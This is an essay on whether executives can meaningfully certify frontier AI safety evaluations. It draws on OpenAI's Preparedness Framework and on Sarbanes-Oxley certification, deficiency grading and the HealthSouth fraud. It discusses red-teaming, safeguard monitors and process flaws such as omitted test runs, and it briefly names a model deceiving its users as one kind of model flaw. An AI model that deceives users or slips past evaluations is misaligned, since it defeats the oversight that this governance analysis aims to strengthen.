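# Executive certification of AI safety evaluations and the escalation of deficiencies

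## What it means for an executive to vouch for an AI safety evaluation

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network without human direction. They use the results to decide whether to train the model further, let their own staff use it, or offer it to the public. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

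Under officer certification, a senior officer signs a statement that certain facts are true, or that staff followed a certain process, and is held responsible if the statement is false. In accounting, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies to sign for their financial reports. Accountants share standards for what correct accounts look like, but AI auditors had no such agreed practices or standards when Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, drawing on their own audits of hiring software.

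Can an officer's signature on an AI safety evaluation mean anything when experts still disagree about what a good evaluation is? And who must be told when someone inside the company finds that the testing itself is defective?

### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI has described its procedure in enough detail for an outsider to follow, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, a set of published rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards and decisions it requires. The details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

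Before any testing, OpenAI chooses which dangers to look for. In the 2025 version, these are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. To qualify, a danger must be capable of causing "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each danger, staff write a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about, and set two thresholds. An AI model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk of a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

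Staff then run the capability tests to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Under the framework, they should therefore use the most powerful system settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Many of the tests are automated, and for each of these OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, staff can follow up with laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.

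The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, based on the scores, the soundness of the test methods and any other evidence it has. Such a judgement can change after further testing. OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that it did.

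A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, which staff also test. They may measure how often red-teamers get past the model's refusals, how reliably monitors catch harmful requests, or how long engineers take to close a known loophole. A Safeguards Report describes the routes to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they worked, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient.

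It can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under that framework, the company records in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This justification is the closest thing in the procedure to a document that an officer could sign.

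The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release the model, and to describing the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise this information, for example to protect trade secrets or safety.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and wider release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An officer might therefore have to sign off on the same model more than once, each time on different evidence.

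### Who wants the model to pass

Nearly everyone in this chain works for the company that hopes to sell the model. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. By default, the person who accepts the remaining risk also answers for the company's revenue. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the team closest to the tests, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

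California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Developers have some incentive to do this, because they lose money and reputation when a dangerous model gets out. Still, a company can publicly hold back one model while accepting a weak safety test of another, and outsiders would struggle to notice the weak test.

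Using outside testers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of firms but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

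### Flaws in the model and flaws in the judging

That objection depends on the difference between a model flaw and a process flaw. A model flaw is something wrong with the model, such as helping with a cyberattack or deceiving its users. A process flaw is something wrong with the way people judge the model. Either can occur without the other. If testers find that a model can plan attacks and the company withholds it, the model is dangerous but the process has worked. If a team skips a required test and the model turns out to be harmless, the company was lucky, and the same omission may let a worse model through next time.

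Three invented cases show what process flaws look like.

Suppose a tester runs the cyberattack tests without letting the model use a command line or run the code it writes. The model solves 30 per cent of the tasks, the warning level is 50, and the Safety Advisory Group hears that there is nothing to worry about. But attackers will have those tools, and OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold partly by what a "tool-augmented" model can do, so the tester has measured the wrong thing. (Switching off *safeguards* for a test is another matter. Developers do that on purpose, to see what a model can do with nothing holding it back.)

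In another case, a launch date is close and the company releases the model before the advisory group has read the Safeguards Report. The tests may have been excellent, but nobody whose job is to question them has reviewed them.

In the last case, staff run a test five times, the model crosses the warning level once, and the report omits that result. If the advisory group never saw the missing result, it made its decision on false premises. If the group saw all five and the company dropped one only from the public version, the decision may be sound, but the public is misinformed. Readers of a published report can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues consider public information insufficient.

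### Four things a signature could assert

An executive who says "I certify our safety evaluation" could mean at least four different things, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to vouch for.

| What the officer asserts | What it might sound like | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The reported facts are true | "The model solved 30 per cent of the cyber tasks." | Test logs |
| Staff followed the process | "The advisory group reviewed the results before release." | Written rules, dated reports, minutes |
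| The process is adequate | "Our tests would have revealed a dangerous model." | Expert judgement, with no agreed standard |
| The model is safe | "Nobody will cause severe harm with this model." | Events after release, and they can only refute it |

The first statement is true even though the tester switched the tools off, because the model did solve 30 per cent. With the omitted run, every figure in the report is correct, but the report is still misleading. A certificate of facts is therefore of little use unless the officer also asserts that the facts are complete and gives the settings under which staff obtained them. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a post in which Anthropic warned that small choices can change a score, including whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged.

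Whether staff followed the process is often a plain matter of record, but a certificate that they did is easier to sign and less informative when the company's rules are loose. OpenAI explicitly allows its leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying. An officer could therefore skip the group's review and certify, perhaps truthfully, that the company had complied with its framework.

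Honest people can disagree about whether an evaluation is adequate. A team can carry out every prescribed test faithfully and still miss the danger because the tests are poor. Anthropic gives the example of a test made of single questions. People extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model may answer the first message well and the fifth badly. The companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lam and colleagues require audit criteria precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on the evidence. Such criteria barely exist for the adequacy of a dangerous-capability test, so an officer who vouches for adequacy is giving an opinion that another competent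 officer might refuse to give.

An executive who states that a model is safe claims more than any test can show. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The company hopes to build towards safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI. It is hard to see how an officer could honestly certify a conclusion that the company's own researchers do not claim they can prove.

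### Who checks whom

People confuse several terms for checking. An *evaluation* tests a model by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. An *audit* compares a company's claims or practices with criteria fixed beforehand, as when an accounting firm compares a financial statement with accounting standards. *Officer certification* is a statement signed by the company officer who is responsible for it. *Auditor attestation* is an outside auditor's signed opinion on what management asserts.

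Lam and colleagues describe a form of AI audit that closely resembles auditor attestation. The company does the testing and supplies the evidence, and the auditor judges the quality of the work. They favor this split because auditors who ran the tests themselves would be judging their own work. The weakness is that the auditor depends on what the company supplies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an outside opinion depends partly on what the company says, so it matters who vouches for those statements and what they risk by doing so.

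Under the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research that thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI gives a "formal attestation". Accountants would call this a certification, because the company is vouching for itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

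Companies usually divide up internal checking according to the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors now calls the Three Lines Model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the operating teams, who make the product and deal with customers, are the first line and bear the basic responsibility for managing risk. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they support the operating teams with expertise but also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line. It takes no part in the core work, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board on whether the other arrangements work.

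Safety testers don't fit neatly into this scheme. In a product launch they are the second line, because they challenge the people who want to launch. But if an officer is to sign for the evaluation process, the testers are the ones operating it, so someone else has to check them. At OpenAI, legal and compliance staff do second-line work by reviewing whether risk management follows the company's framework. Internal audit, the third line, is "almost entirely absent" from developers' published rules, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

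The gap affects who learns of problems. OpenAI's response plan for safety incidents sets out procedures for judging how severe an event is, notifying internal teams and reporting to authorities within legal deadlines. The *Preparedness Framework* is much vaguer about breaches of the evaluation rules themselves. Any employee may raise a concern, and the company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework has no scale for rating the seriousness of a breach and no deadline for telling the board.

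## Sarbanes-Oxley: what officers sign and where control weaknesses are reported

Congress required American executives to certify their companies' financial reports after two accounting frauds. Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress two months after the bankruptcy that he had believed the company was in strong financial condition when he left. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which let it report profits when it had made losses. WorldCom's internal auditors had found the entries and taken them to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. President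 Bush signed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* on 30 July, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

Congress left much of the detail to two bodies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, writes the rules for the companies and their officers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created under the SEC's supervision, sets standards for their auditors. Most of these rules and standards concern controls, such as a rule that the person who approves an invoice may not also pay it. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, stress that controls reduce the risk of a wrong financial report but can't eliminate it, which is why the standard is "reasonable assurance".

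### The certificate, clause by clause

Under Section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify every quarterly and annual report. The SEC set out the wording in its *Final Rule* (2002), and the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002) warned clients that the SEC allowed no changes to it, even ones that seemed harmless. An officer with doubts can therefore correct the report, disclose the problem in it, or refuse to sign, but can't soften the wording of the certification.

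The officer first states that they have reviewed the report. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for officers preparing to sign, takes this to mean that they have read and understood the entire filing and could give a reason for believing each statement in it.

The officer then certifies two things about the report's contents, both based on the officer's knowledge. The first is that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need in order not to be misled. The second is that the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The SEC reads "fairly present" as requiring more than compliance with accounting standards, so an officer can't defend a misleading picture by showing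 that each entry followed the rules.

The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" protects an honest officer whose subordinates have deceived them. On its own, it would also encourage officers to stay uninformed, because knowing less would make signing less risky.

The next clause makes it harder for officers to plead ignorance. They state, without limiting the statement to what they know, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed those controls to bring material information to their attention. They also state that they have evaluated whether the controls work and have given their conclusions in the report. An executive who later says "nobody told me" may be telling the truth, because a well-designed system can fail, but they will have to explain how the controls they certified failed.

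The SEC's form splits these controls into two kinds. *Disclosure controls* bring everything that belongs in an SEC filing, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a big customer, to the people who decide what to disclose. *Internal control over financial reporting* covers the accounts. Officers evaluate the disclosure controls every quarter. They assess internal control over financial reporting once a year and disclose important changes to it in between. Congress had allowed the evaluation to date from up to 90 days before the report, but since 2003 the SEC has required officers to state their conclusions as of the last day of the period the report covers.

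Officers also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in the controls. They must also report any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in the controls. For example, a finance manager who pads his travel expenses by $2,000 has no visible effect on a large company's accounts, but he may also approve its journal entries. The SEC's form ties these disclosures to the officers' "most recent evaluation". An officer who evaluates carelessly will have less to disclose, and the auditor's own testing has to find what the officer missed.

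Finally, Congress wanted investors to learn of significant changes in the controls after the evaluation, including repairs to known weaknesses.

An officer who signs these certifications vouches for some facts, for having carried out certain steps, and for a conclusion about whether the controls work. The officer does not promise that the business is sound or that its shares are worth buying.

### Criminal penalties and lost bonuses

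Section 302 sets no penalty of its own. The SEC can sue over a false certification, but Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) found that the agency seldom did so without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

Section 906, now part of the federal criminal code, contains the criminal penalties. It requires another, shorter statement from the same two officers that the report fully complies with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement has no knowledge qualifier and does not mention controls, but to convict an officer, a prosecutor must prove that the officer knew the report fell short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the certification was willful.

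The two offences differ little, because both require the officer to know that the report falls short. The willful offence also requires the officer to act "willfully", a term Congress did not define. Courts usually read it in criminal statutes to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, which would limit the heavier penalty to officers who knew that signing was a crime. Neither offence covers an officer who was merely careless.

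An officer can also lose money under the Act without proof of a crime. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, Section 304 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty report was first published, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The section's wording does not require the misconduct to be their own.

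### Signatures from below

The chief executive of a company with forty subsidiaries doesn't personally check its invoices or count its stock. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, in which lower managers sign for their own areas before the senior officers sign for the whole. The Act doesn't require this, but companies adopted it to give officers a basis for what they sign.

A typical certification round starts a few weeks before the report is due. The controller of each business unit, who runs its accounting, receives a form asking whether the unit's figures are complete, whether staff performed the listed controls, what has changed since last quarter, and whether the controller knows of any fraud or deficiency. The controller may collect similar forms from subordinates. The completed forms go to the finance chief's staff or to a disclosure committee, a group of senior managers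 that decides what belongs in the report. Staff follow up on every exception, and the chief executive and finance chief then sign their certifications.

The forms are useful mainly for the exceptions managers report on them. Suppose the controller in Brazil writes that she could not confirm the value of the stock in one warehouse. The finance chief now knows about the problem, and can't truthfully certify the figures "based on my knowledge" until someone has resolved it or shown that it is immaterial. Learning this a week before the deadline is inconvenient but useful. If no form reports an exception in any quarter, either the company is very well run or its managers are signing without checking.

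The sub-certification form also has to ask people about things they can know. A warehouse manager can vouch for a stock count, but not for whether the group's accounts "fairly present" its results. Some companies copy the wording of the Section 302 certificate and send it to lower-level managers anyway, so they collect many signatures but learn little. Sub-certificates also don't transfer responsibility to the people who sign them, because Congress made the certifying officers responsible for the controls and gave them no way to delegate that responsibility.

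### The yearly assessment and its yardsticks

Section 404 also requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for the controls over the accounts, and to assess there whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion on the controls too.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) requires the auditor to test the controls and form an independent opinion on whether they are effective, not just review management's assessment. A common method is the walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin through the company's systems until it appears in the accounts, questioning staff at each important step. The standard ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: asking staff whether they performed a control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents,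 and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

Management must make its own assessment, and the auditor obtains a signed statement that management did not base it on the auditor's tests and has disclosed every deficiency it found. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

These opinions depend on two sets of agreed criteria. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the American accounting standards, define what counts as a correct financial statement and what counts as a misstatement. For controls, the SEC requires management to choose a recognised framework from a body that consulted the public while drafting it, and the auditor must use the same framework.

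American companies nearly always choose the framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, known as COSO, a private group of accounting and finance associations. COSO published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It divides internal control into five components:

- the control environment, meaning the integrity, competence and lines of authority on which the rest depends;
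- risk assessment, in which the company works out what could go wrong in its reporting;
- control activities, such as approvals, reconciliations and the separation of duties;
- information and communication, which get the right facts to the people who need them;
- monitoring, which tests whether the other components still work.

COSO does not dictate particular controls, so a bank and a bakery can both satisfy it with very different procedures. The criteria leave a good deal to judgement, but under PCAOB standards nobody may call the controls effective if even one material weakness exists. Another accountant can therefore test an officer's claim that a company's controls are adequate against the same framework, and explain why if it is wrong. Lam and colleagues were asking for criteria of this kind for auditing AI systems.

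Some companies do not need the auditor's opinion. According to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*, the requirement starts at a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of $75 million. Since 2020 the SEC has also excused companies with a float under $700 million if their yearly revenue is below $100 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012) describes an exemption of up to five years that Congress created in 2012 for certain young companies with revenue under $1 billion. These exemptions cover only the auditor's opinion. Management must still assess the controls, although a newly listed company may leave the assessment out of its first annual report.

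In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's opinion on controls. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of public reporting would still need one. By the SEC's estimate, reported in Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* (2026), about 81 per cent of reporting companies would be exempt, but they account for only about 6.5 per cent of total public float. The SEC blames the growth of reporting rules for part of the fall in the number of reporting companies, from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had designed the lighter regime as a temporary on-ramp and that the proposal would make it the permanent default. The rules were still at the proposal stage on 23 November, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), with final versions expected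 in early 2027. If the SEC adopts them, officers of most listed companies will still have to certify their controls, but auditors will not have to give an opinion on them.

### How accountants grade a weakness

Under AS 2201, a deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff to prevent or catch misstatements in time during their normal work. A deficiency in *design* means that a necessary control is missing, or that an existing one would fail even if staff followed it perfectly. A deficiency in *operation* means that staff don't carry out a well-designed control as intended, or that the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well.

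Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, suffered badly from the second kind. According to Panko and Ordway, a currency trader named John Rusnak began losing money around 1997 and invented trades to hide the losses. Back-office staff were supposed to confirm trades independently, but Rusnak persuaded them that his invented trades needed no confirmation because they came in offsetting pairs, with no cash changing hands. His losses had reached $691 million by the time a back-office supervisor noticed the missing confirmations and told management.

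Accountants sort deficiencies into three grades.

| Grade | Test | Whom the auditor tells in writing | Do investors learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or not working as designed | Management; the auditor also lets the audit committee know of the letter | No |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee | Usually not |
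| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught in time | Management and the audit committee | Yes, in the reports of management and the auditor |

The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. American accounting standards classify the likelihood of future events as "remote", "reasonably possible" or "probable", and either of the last two counts as a reasonable possibility. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage. The PCAOB's earlier standard used the phrase "more than a remote likelihood", which formally covers the same range, but the Board changed it in 2007 because companies and auditors were treating very unlikely errors as if they qualified.

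To judge how large an error could be, the auditor looks at the amounts that pass through the faulty control. Panko and Ordway cite 5 per cent of revenue as the usual threshold for a material error. The SEC's staff have warned since 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, because a much smaller error can turn a loss into a profit.

A hypothetical software company illustrates the test. It has yearly revenue of $200 million and a profit of $50 million. It requires a second accountant to check every contract worth more than $1 million before anyone books the revenue. The second accountant leaves, nobody replaces her for three months, and $40 million of contracts go through unchecked. The auditor later reviews them all and finds that every one was booked correctly.

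The company may have a material weakness even if no misstatement occurred, because severity under AS 2201 depends on whether the controls could reasonably have let one through. These contracts are large, the accounting takes judgement, and for three months no control would have caught a mistake before the accounts were published. The auditor's opinion is about the controls, which the company will use again next quarter. The PCAOB therefore forbids auditors to infer from an absence of errors that a control works.

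Before settling on a grade, the auditor considers *compensating controls*, other checks that would have caught the same error. A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch an error that could be material. If the company's finance staff compare booked revenue every month with signed contracts and customers' payments, they would probably catch a wrongly booked contract before the accounts were published, and the auditor could lower the grade. If they only compare total revenue with the budget and ask questions when the two differ by more than 10 per cent, they would miss an error of $15 million.

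A compensating control also works better if it doesn't depend on the person it is meant to check. As a second control on Rusnak, Allfirst limited his "value at risk", an estimate of how much his positions might lose. The back office should have calculated it from independent data, but he persuaded staff to use data from his own computer.

Several deficiencies that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness even if none would alone, and the auditor has to look for such combinations. Panko and Ordway worried that deficiencies in spreadsheets could add up in this way. Audits of spreadsheets in real use had found errors in 94 per cent, and one firm they mention used more than 200 spreadsheets in its financial planning.

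The PCAOB also lists four signs that a material weakness exists:

- any fraud by senior management, however small;
- a restatement of past accounts to correct a material misstatement;
- a material misstatement that the auditor finds in the current accounts and that the company's own controls would have missed;
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee.

Actual failures count heavily in judging controls. A restatement is strong evidence that the controls failed, but a clean record is weak evidence that they worked. The last sign is unusual because the auditor must judge the audit committee that hired it.

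Since 2007, a significant deficiency has been defined by whether it is important enough for the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The earlier standard included a threshold of likelihood or size, but the current definition does not. An auditor therefore chooses this grade largely by deciding whether the audit committee ought to hear about the problem.

### Who must hear about it

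Because the audit committee is central to the system, Section 301 requires every member to be a board director who takes no other fee from the company and has no other affiliation with it. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor and settles the auditor's disagreements with management. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that doesn't comply, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. When a chief executive reports a deficiency to the audit committee under Section 302, the report goes to directors who do not depend on the chief executive for their pay.

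Auditors must report significant deficiencies and material weaknesses to the audit committee in writing before they issue their report on the controls. If they conclude that the committee itself is ineffective, they must tell the full board in writing. If there is a material weakness, they must also issue an adverse opinion, which states publicly that the controls are not effective. If management left the weakness out of its assessment, the auditors must tell investors about the omission and describe the weakness.

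Under AS 2201, auditors do not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and they should not issue a report stating that they noticed none. The absence of lesser deficiencies from an auditor's report is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Employees can complain without going through management. Section 301 requires the audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, controls and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Congress did not specify what the committee must do with a complaint or how quickly. Another part of the Act protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting fraud.

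Section 307 required the SEC to write a rule for lawyers who represent companies before it. Under that rule, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or something similar must report it to the company's chief lawyer or chief executive. If that person doesn't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee made up only of outside directors, or the full board. The SEC considered making lawyers resign and notify it when the board failed to act, but never adopted that requirement. Lawyers may disclose a violation to the SEC in some circumstances, but they don't have to.

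Only the auditor's duty to report illegal acts can require notice to the government by a fixed deadline. It comes from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, before Enron. An auditor who learns of a likely illegal act must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The matter can end there if the company deals with it. The auditor must report directly to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, neither management nor the board has properly remedied it in time, and that failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.

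If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may resign but must still send the report. To make reporting easier, Congress barred private lawsuits against auditors over what they write in the report.

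The earlier steps have no such deadline, and an auditor and a company can spend weeks disputing whether an act was illegal or a remedy adequate. A material weakness without an illegal act does not trigger the deadline either. The company must tell its investors about the weakness, but no one has to notify the SEC the next day.

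## How well the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates have worked

Within a few years, Sarbanes-Oxley required officers to sign certificates, auditors to test controls, and audit committees to be independent, and it lengthened prison terms for fraud. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in company accounts after 2002. The effect of certification is unusually easy to see in the fraud at HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation clinics across the United States, because the certificate and the new penalties reached its officers in August 2002, before most of the other changes.

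### The HealthSouth case

Between 1996 and 2002, HealthSouth executives added about $2.7 billion of invented income to the company's accounts. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, lists thirteen letters dated from February 1997 to August 2002. Prosecutors alleged that in each letter Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, falsely assured the outside auditors that the company had properly recorded its material transactions.

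The finance chief, Weston Smith, was afraid to sign the new certificate. On 5 August 2002, six days after President Bush signed the Act, Smith told a fellow executive, Bill Owens, that he would quit rather than sign, according to Owens's testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth’s Alleged Coverup Detailed*. Smith later gave the same account on the witness stand, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated* reports that the law's long prison terms worried him. He signed anyway, and both men testified that Scrushy had persuaded him with a plan to end the fraud, lower the earnings forecasts and split the company in two. Owens added that Smith was to become finance chief of the half with clean accounts.

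Smith certified the quarterly report on 14 August. According to the Justice Department, the report overstated HealthSouth's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion. The department believed its case against Smith was the country's first criminal charge of false certification.

The certificate seems to have changed what the conspirators did. Prosecutors alleged that they agreed to stop inventing profits, but to leave more than $1 billion of invented assets on the books and shrink the figure slowly, without attracting attention. The company told investors that new Medicare rules had cut earnings by $175 million. Investors learned of the fraud only when the SEC sued in March 2003. So an officer's fear of signing may have kept the fraud from growing without exposing it.

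It is also hard to say how much of this was due to the signature itself. That summer, some of the accounting staff, who had no certificate to sign, told their supervisors they would make no more false entries. They may have been reacting to the same prison terms.

The indictment also alleges that the conspirators, who had misled the company's own auditors for years, made few or no false entries for clinics in certain states because regulators there required separate audits of some facilities.

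### Why the jury acquitted Scrushy

Smith was the first of 15 HealthSouth executives to plead guilty. A grand jury indicted Scrushy later in 2003 on 85 counts, and prosecutors had cut these to 58 by September 2004 (The Seattle Times, *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy*, 2005). Before the trial, the federal court in northern Alabama held that Section 906 was not unconstitutionally vague. Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2004) called this the first ruling on the question.

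Five former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud. His lawyers replied that they had run it themselves and hidden it from him. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

Many lawyers blamed the location of the trial. Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times (*Hometown Victory for Scrushy*, 2005) that in a neutral city, a jury with some business experience would have convicted quickly. Coffee also pointed out that false certification was only one of the 36 counts. Other lawyers thought jurors who had cleared Scrushy of fraud were unlikely to convict him on that count alone.

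To convict under Section 906, a jury has to find that the officer knew the report was false, and in a fraud case an officer who knew that was usually part of the fraud. Juries therefore tend to convict or acquit on the certification and fraud counts together. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer who represents company directors and officers, told The New York Sun (*Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*) that the certification charge was "just another variation" on the basic charge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004) notes that even before 2002, anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report with the SEC risked up to ten years in prison.

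Only the Section 302 certificate includes the clause about controls, which counters the excuse "nobody told me". An officer who built a system that kept him uninformed therefore has a defence under Section 906 if the jury believes he did not know.

The civil case against Scrushy ended differently. The SEC had to show only that its allegations were more likely true than not, and he settled in 2007 for $81 million. The court also permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC 2007).

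### How often officers face a charge

By the Act's tenth anniversary in July 2012, only a handful of people had faced criminal charges over false certification, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2012). The SEC had brought more than 200 civil cases that invoked the certification rules. Reuters attributed the small number of prosecutions to prosecutors often preferring familiar charges such as fraud, and to companies having taken steps to shield their top officers.

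Treasury & Risk (2012) summarised the legal blogger Allison Frankel's argument that sub-certification, in which managers sign forms vouching for their own areas, partly explained why regulators had brought few certification cases and won even fewer. The forms help an honest chief executive find problems, but they also help a dishonest one argue that he relied in good faith on his managers. A prosecutor would then have to show that he knew the forms were wrong.

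According to Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, the SEC can go further than a prosecutor because its certification rule also covers carelessness. They studied how the SEC has enforced the rule since 2002 and found that it has never brought a case for careless certification alone, and has apparently brought only one for knowing false certification alone. Otherwise, it adds the certification claim to a fraud case, usually against the officers of a small company. They describe cases against officers of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". In a summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they count fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 financial year alone.

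Steinberg and Steinberg consider this a deliberate policy and a failure. A low number of cases could also mean that nearly all officers certified carefully, but it would be surprising if no officer in more than twenty years had been careless enough to justify a case that did not involve fraud.

In 2014 the SEC charged the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a small computer equipment company in Florida, with making false statements about its controls. Management's report said that the chief executive had taken part in assessing the controls, but the SEC alleged that he hadn't. It also alleged that both men had certified that they had told the auditors about all significant deficiencies, when they had hidden weak controls over the company's inventory. The finance chief settled and the chief executive contested the charges.

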